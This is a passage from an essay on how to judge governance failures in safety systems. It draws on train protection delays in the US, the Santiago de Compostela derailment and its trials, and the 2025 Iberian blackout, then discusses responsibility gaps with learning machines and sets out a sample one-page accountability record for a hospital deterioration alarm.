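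Collisions had also become much rarer without PTC. Trains cites federal data showing that main-line collisions fell by 91 percent between 1975 and 2018. A British company facing figures like these could reasonably have argued that the cost of fitting PTC everywhere was grossly disproportionate.

The railroads also said the technology was not ready. CNN (2019) reported that they repeatedly cited "expense and technological complications" when asking for more time. One railroad's locomotives had to work with equipment on another's track, so installing the system was harder than fitting a device to each train. The system Congress required in 2008 used radio and satellites, so the figure of 154 accidents probably overstates what a railroad could have prevented with 1970s equipment.

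But some railroads were ready much sooner than others. Metrolink expected to finish before the original deadline, according to NTSB's *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015). The extensions also contributed to deaths. KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* reports 298 deaths through May 2015, and the final total was seven higher. Some of those seven deaths may have been unavoidable, since some railroads could not have met the first deadline even with a serious effort.

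The decades without a national requirement for positive train control (PTC) are weak evidence of a governance failure, because officials had weighed the cost and Congress eventually overruled them. The evidence is stronger for particular routes, such as one south of Seattle that opened in December 2017 without working PTC. On the first day of service, an Amtrak train took a 30 mph curve at nearly 80 mph and derailed, killing three people.

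The organisations that opened the line knew about the curve and that PTC was not ready. They could have delayed the opening, lowered the speed limit in stages before the curve or put a second qualified person in the cab, and none of these remedies required billions of dollars. The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed the local transit agency's failure to provide an effective safeguard at the curve before the driver's inadequate training. This case meets all four conditions.

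PTC still needed oversight after it was installed. In 2023, the NTSB called for improvements to the system, and the railroads' trade association replied that railroads were already working to enhance it (Carrier Management, 2023).

### The Santiago de Compostela derailment

On 24 July 2013, a Spanish high-speed train reached a curve at Angrois, just outside Santiago de Compostela, at more than twice the 80 km/h limit. It derailed, killing 79 people by the trial court's count and injuring 143. The driver, Francisco Garzón, had been on the phone to the train's conductor for 100 seconds, during which a train at 200 km/h travels about 5.6 kilometres.

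The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) can brake a train that is going too fast. The line had ERTMS, but its trackside equipment did not cover the curve, and the equipment on the train was switched off. The older Spanish system still in use, ASFA, left it to the driver to slow down for the curve.

Bustos (2026) explains in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial* how the train lost this protection. The on-board equipment had faults that caused unexpected stops and delays, so in June 2012 Renfe, the train operator, asked to switch it off. Adif, the state company that manages the track, agreed. The shutdown was initially meant to last a month, but the equipment was still off when the train crashed 13 months later.

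Engineers had warned of a derailment risk before the line opened in 2011. The signalling contractors identified the risk and proposed ERTMS, noting that ASFA alone would not cover it. Staff at Ineco, a public engineering company, advised against running this type of train on the stretch without ERTMS.

In July 2024, Judge Elena Fernández Currás convicted both Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former head of traffic safety, and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024) reports that she found it "incomprehensible" that a line with such a good protection system lacked it where it was so obviously needed.

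Crónica Económica, a Spanish news site, reported that she blamed Garzón for taking a call that was not urgent without checking where he was, although he knew the line and the curve. She blamed Cortabitarte for certifying the line as safe despite the contractors' analysis. Adif had never assessed the risk of replacing ERTMS with ASFA, and she held that Cortabitarte's post obliged him by law and contract to ensure the line was safe. He had told the court that assessing the track's risks was not his job, according to Spain in English.

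In a final ruling in January 2026, an appeal court in A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte by two votes to one and upheld Garzón's sentence. The majority reasoned mainly that no clear rule in 2011 had required a further risk study, that nobody had proved with near-certainty that a study would have prevented the crash, and that judges had to assess Cortabitarte's conduct without hindsight. The dissenting judge, Marta Canales Gantes, thought that European railway standards did require a risk assessment and that Cortabitarte had signed the safety certificate without checking compliance.

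The second reason would protect many officials in his position. Suppose a study would have had a 90 percent chance of recommending protection at the curve, Adif a 90 percent chance of then installing it in time, and the protection a 90 percent chance of stopping the train. The chance of all three is about 73 percent, which might satisfy a civil court but is far from certain. The case against the driver had only one step, because the train would have stayed on the track if he had braked. Criminal courts will therefore tend to convict the last person in the chain even when earlier decisions mattered just as much.

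If no rule required Adif to study the risk, as the first reason for the acquittal holds, then whoever wrote the rules had left it possible for one distracted driver to kill dozens of people. Praza Pública's *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois* (2026) makes this point, describing the acquittal as paradoxically damaging to the reputation of Spain's railways. The majority may have been right about Cortabitarte's criminal liability, but its reasoning strengthens the case that governance failed.

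All four conditions hold at Santiago. Specialists had identified the danger and the remedy in writing, Adif had the authority to act, and it let a temporary switch-off continue for over a year without assessing the risk. Naming the person who should answer for this is much harder. Investigating judges named several dozen Adif managers and technicians as suspects, but only Cortabitarte and Garzón stood trial, according to Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026). Several judges complained that Adif's complicated structure and fragmented railway rules made it hard to establish who was responsible.

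Even the one remaining conviction may have little practical effect. In October 2026 a judge suspended Garzón's entry to prison while the government considers a pardon (El Español, *La jueza suspende la entrada a prisión del maquinista de Angrois*, 2026). A victims' group lamented that after 13 years nobody was responsible (Pérez Vilar, *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la suspensión de su entrada*, 2026).

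The safety work was also slow. After the crash, Adif identified more than 300 places on its network where the permitted speed changed sharply. Praza Pública's *Outro accidente na alta velocidade* (2026) reports that the railway did not finish carrying out the investigators' nine recommendations until 2023.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Portugal's grid took about 12 hours to restore and Spain's almost 16, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded in its final report, published in March 2026, that the blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

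Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Shortly after half past twelve, the voltage in Spain began to rise quickly. Protective devices disconnect power plants when the voltage is too high, to prevent damage to their equipment. But many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Three groups of plants, producing about 2,000 megawatts in total, disconnected within 20 seconds.

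The slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explain how the main controls and protections performed.

| Control or protection | What happened | What the rules or design required |
|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage protection at power plants | Disconnected plants, some of them too early | Plants could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, but the grid's normal range went up to 435 kV |
| Automatic cuts to customers' supply | Activated but could not stop the collapse | The design did not account for fast voltage changes |
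| Voltage control by conventional power stations | Had too little effect; some stations missed their targets | Stations had to meet targets 75 percent of the time, with no required speed of response and no financial penalty |
| Voltage control by wind and solar plants | Plants with fixed settings did not respond to voltage | Most plants kept reactive power in fixed proportion to their output |
| Shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power | About 58 percent of capacity was connected; staff had no time to connect the rest | Staff switched them by hand |

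The blackout therefore involved both missed and false interventions. Protective devices disconnected plants, sometimes at voltages the devices should have tolerated, while the controls that could have lowered the voltage were too slow, too weak or not in use. Disconnecting a solar farm may protect its owner's equipment and still endanger everyone else's supply. The automatic cuts to customers' supply were also poorly suited to the emergency, because reducing demand tends to raise voltage further.

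People had some reason to foresee the danger, though less than at Santiago. ENTSO-E's panel described the event as the first of its kind. But a witness told an inquiry in the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house, that disconnections of generating plants and customers had increased 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023. The witness also cited high-voltage disconnections on 22 April, six days before the blackout. In another session, a speaker said that companies including Iberdrola had warned the grid operator about abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and that morning.

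The evidence that a workable intervention existed is stronger. EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, noted that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this capability. The grid operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025. More automatic switching of reactors was also feasible, and ENTSO-E's panel stressed that the technology for its recommendations already existed.

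The parties disagree about who should have acted. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, has blamed conventional power stations that did not control voltage as required and plants that disconnected too early. The generating companies argue that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with too little voltage control available. Companies with an interest in the answer have funded some of the technical work on the blackout, such as EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which Iberdrola and Endesa paid for.

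ENTSO-E's panel found shortcomings at the operator, at the generators and in the rules, but expressly left liability to national authorities. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, a commentary from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that the key problem was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control" and rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

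Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened its first disciplinary cases in April 2026. They include one against Red Eléctrica and, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026), 19 concerning power plants. Delfineo's *Spain probes grid operator Red Eléctrica over 'very serious' breaches* (2026) describes the alleged breaches by Red Eléctrica as "very serious" and those by the large generating companies as "serious". The CNMC opened more cases a week later and stressed that the alleged breaches do not by themselves establish what caused the blackout, according to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*. The cases can last up to 18 months, so some decisions may not come until late 2027.

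The CNMC is in an awkward position because it is judging the companies in a dispute that is partly about its own rules. CNMC (2026) maintained that the system had adequate regulatory tools at the time to guarantee supply. ENTSO-E's panel found that the rules didn't specify how fast conventional power stations had to respond and imposed no financial consequence for missing the target, and it called for regulation to adapt. The CNMC had three representatives on the panel and has relevant expertise, but someone else should judge whether it changed the rules quickly enough.

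On this evidence, Spain's handling of voltage control probably meets the test. Spain had a useful capability that nobody was using, and the bodies with authority to change this had not done so in time. A single plant that disconnected too early may be only the owner's breach, but it is evidence of a wider failure if the breach went on for a long time and nobody checked. The CNMC suspects that some breaches lasted that long, but has not yet proved it.

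Missing records may prevent a full account of what happened. pv magazine, which covers the solar industry, reported that several plant owners had no fault records to explain why their plants disconnected before the blackout. The panel could not determine the cause of some disconnections.

### Hindsight, cost and many hands

One objection to the test is that a warning always looks important after a disaster. Adif's list of more than 300 sharp speed changes partly supports this objection. An official in 2011 was responsible for a whole network with many such places, and the curve at Angrois did not have the significance it has now. If engineers send an organisation 200 warnings a year, its managers cannot treat each one as a forecast of catastrophe.

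A fair investigator can allow for this by using only documents that existed before the accident and reading the other warnings too, to judge whether the organisation had a sensible way of ranking them. Adif does badly even by this standard, because its contractors had identified a derailment risk and the protection needed against it, and Adif removed that protection from the train without a study.

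Boards also have to turn down some useful safety measures. If every refusal were judged a governance failure after an accident, managers would buy whatever looked best at an inquiry, even if it saved few lives. The fourth condition is meant to prevent this. A board that compared the cost with a realistic estimate of the risk, looked for cheaper alternatives and set a date to reconsider has governed the risk, even if its decision turns out badly.

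The most difficult objection is that a finding of "governance failure" can let everyone avoid answering for what happened. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. At Santiago, divided responsibility protected almost everyone except the driver. A board may welcome a finding that "the system" failed because no director is named.

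An investigator who finds a governance failure should identify an office, a date and the decision its holder should have made. Saying that Adif's head of traffic safety should have demanded a risk study in July 2012, when the month-long switch-off was due to end, is much more useful than saying "Adif had a poor safety culture", because it gives a specific person something to answer. That person may have a good defence, such as never having been told about the extension, and the investigator can use it to identify the next office to examine.

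Thompson's remedy was to design responsibility into organisations before anything goes wrong. Ryan Conmy and colleagues apply this idea to automated systems. They recommend that the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe to use, should state which roles are responsible for which risks. They accept that developers cannot record every decision that affects safety, so somebody has to choose the few that matter most.

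### Learning systems and the responsibility gap

The accidents at Santiago and on the Iberian grid involved rules that engineers had written. Some philosophers think machines that learn raise a deeper problem, because nobody may be responsible for what they do, even in a well-run organisation.

Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can do both, and a user who ignores the manual becomes responsible instead. But a machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can fully predict or control it. Blaming either would be unjust, and the machine cannot take the blame. Matthias concluded that society must stop using such machines or face a gap that traditional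 ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

The argument has some force for individual errors, because the engineers behind a learned sepsis alert cannot predict which patient it will miss. The maker of a float switch likewise cannot predict which tank will overflow, yet nobody concludes that float switches create a responsibility gap. In both cases, people can estimate the miss rate, decide whether to accept it and provide a back-up. They can fairly answer for those decisions even if they could not foresee the particular error.

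Matthias's argument is stronger when a system continues to learn after deployment, because last month's miss rate may no longer apply. Even then, somebody chose to let the system change without testing each new version. An organisation that cannot measure a safety system's miss rate has a reason not to rely on it.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that Matthias's gap is several different problems, and that not only learning but also complicated organisations, unclear laws and poor design can cause them.

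| Gap | What goes wrong | Example from a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody is fairly to blame for the harm | Each manager controlled only a small part of the decision |
| Moral accountability | Those involved cannot explain their actions to the people affected | A doctor cannot tell a family why the alarm stayed silent |
| Public accountability | Officials cannot explain the system to the public | A health authority has no figures on missed patients |
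| Active responsibility | People do not recognise or accept a duty to prevent harm | The supplier and the hospital each assume the other is checking the miss rate |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that these gaps in responsibility are a new problem but not an inevitable one, and that no single technical or legal fix would solve it. They recommend designing both the machine and the organisation around it for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and at least one person involved in designing or using it should understand its abilities and accept moral responsibility for it.

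Their account fits the evidence better than Matthias's. At Santiago there was a serious gap in culpability and no learning software, while a hospital that measures and manages a learned alert may have no gap. The risk in their remedy is that an organisation could appoint a responsible person without providing a budget or the power to stop the system. The appointee would then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

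### A one-page record before deployment

Before a safety system goes into use, an organisation can apply the test by writing down what it expects the system to do and who will act if the system doesn't. The record should fit on one page so that a busy manager will read it and an investigator can compare it with the log line by line.

The example below is for a deterioration alarm at an invented hospital. The alarm uses machine-learning software to estimate, from a patient's vital signs and blood tests, the chance that within 12 hours the patient will suffer a cardiac arrest, need emergency intensive care or die unexpectedly. The figures illustrate the method and are not clinical advice.

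| Entry | Hospital deterioration alarm, version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| When it must act | Alert the patient's nurse within five minutes when the estimated risk reaches 5 percent. Covers adults on general wards, but not maternity patients or people receiving end-of-life care. |
| Accepted miss rate | No more than 20 percent of deteriorations, and no more than six false alerts for each true one. Measure both every three months, with separate figures for each ward and for nights. |
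| Owner | The medical director, by name, with authority to change the threshold, pay for extra staff or withdraw the alarm. A named deputy covers absences. |
| Override rules | A senior doctor may mute alerts for one patient for up to four hours and must enter a reason. Nobody may mute a whole ward. |
| Action when unavailable | After ten minutes without data, the system phones the nurse in charge. Nurses then check high-risk patients every hour and others every four hours. If this lasts eight hours, the owner decides whether the ward may admit new patients. |
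| Logs | Inputs, risk estimates, software version, alerts sent, alerts muted and staff response times. The hospital keeps its own copy. |
| Review | Every three months, before any software update, and within a week of a serious missed case. One reviewer comes from outside the hospital. If the miss rate exceeds 20 percent, the owner must record a decision within 14 days. |

A hospital should have reasons for the alert threshold it sets. If the goal is to minimize expected harm, alerting at a 5 percent risk implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alert. If the medical director thinks a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold should be about 2 percent, and the hospital will need more staff to respond to the extra alerts.

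Suppose the hospital has 1,000 deteriorations a year. At the accepted rates, the alarm will catch 800 of them and raise up to 4,800 false alerts, so staff will answer up to about 15 alerts a day. If routine checks by nurses catch three-quarters of the 200 deteriorations the alarm misses, both will miss the remaining 50. The medical director should see that number before signing, because a general promise of "better patient safety" leaves it out.

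The entry on what to do when the system is unavailable needs the most thought. In October 2026, two trains collided at Urda, in the Spanish province of Toledo, killing 69 people. Spain's transport minister said that after a technical failure the control centre had given one train an "inexplicable" order to continue at normal speed, and it hit another train stopped on the same track. The investigation is still under way. Praza Pública's *De Angrois a Urda* (2026) explains that high-speed control systems stop every train when they detect a technical problem, and that the danger rises sharply when trains have to start moving again and depend more on people. A plan that covers only the moment of failure leaves out the restart, so the hospital should also decide who confirms that the alarm is working again before nurses return to their normal checks.

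After a missed case, an investigator can use the record to decide where to start. If the alarm was working and its miss rate was within the limit, the case may be one of the 200 the hospital accepted, and the investigator can turn to the nurses' checks. If the alarm was down for three hours and nobody checked the patient, the log will show whether the system phoned the nurse in charge. If it did, but the ward had too few nurses for hourly checks, the investigator should ask why the medical director approved a plan the ward could not carry out.

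A record can be as misleading as Buncefield's safety report, so the hospital should test it by switching off the alarm on one ward, with extra staff standing by, and timing the response. If the phone call goes to an empty office, the hospital will then find out during a drill rather than an emergency.

Without a written record of its accepted miss rate, a hospital would have no document to show a court that it had considered the risk. Lawyers may still advise against keeping one, because a claimant could present it as proof that the hospital planned to miss 200 patients a year, and some jurors would probably find that figure shocking. But the hospital would miss those patients whether or not it recorded the rate.
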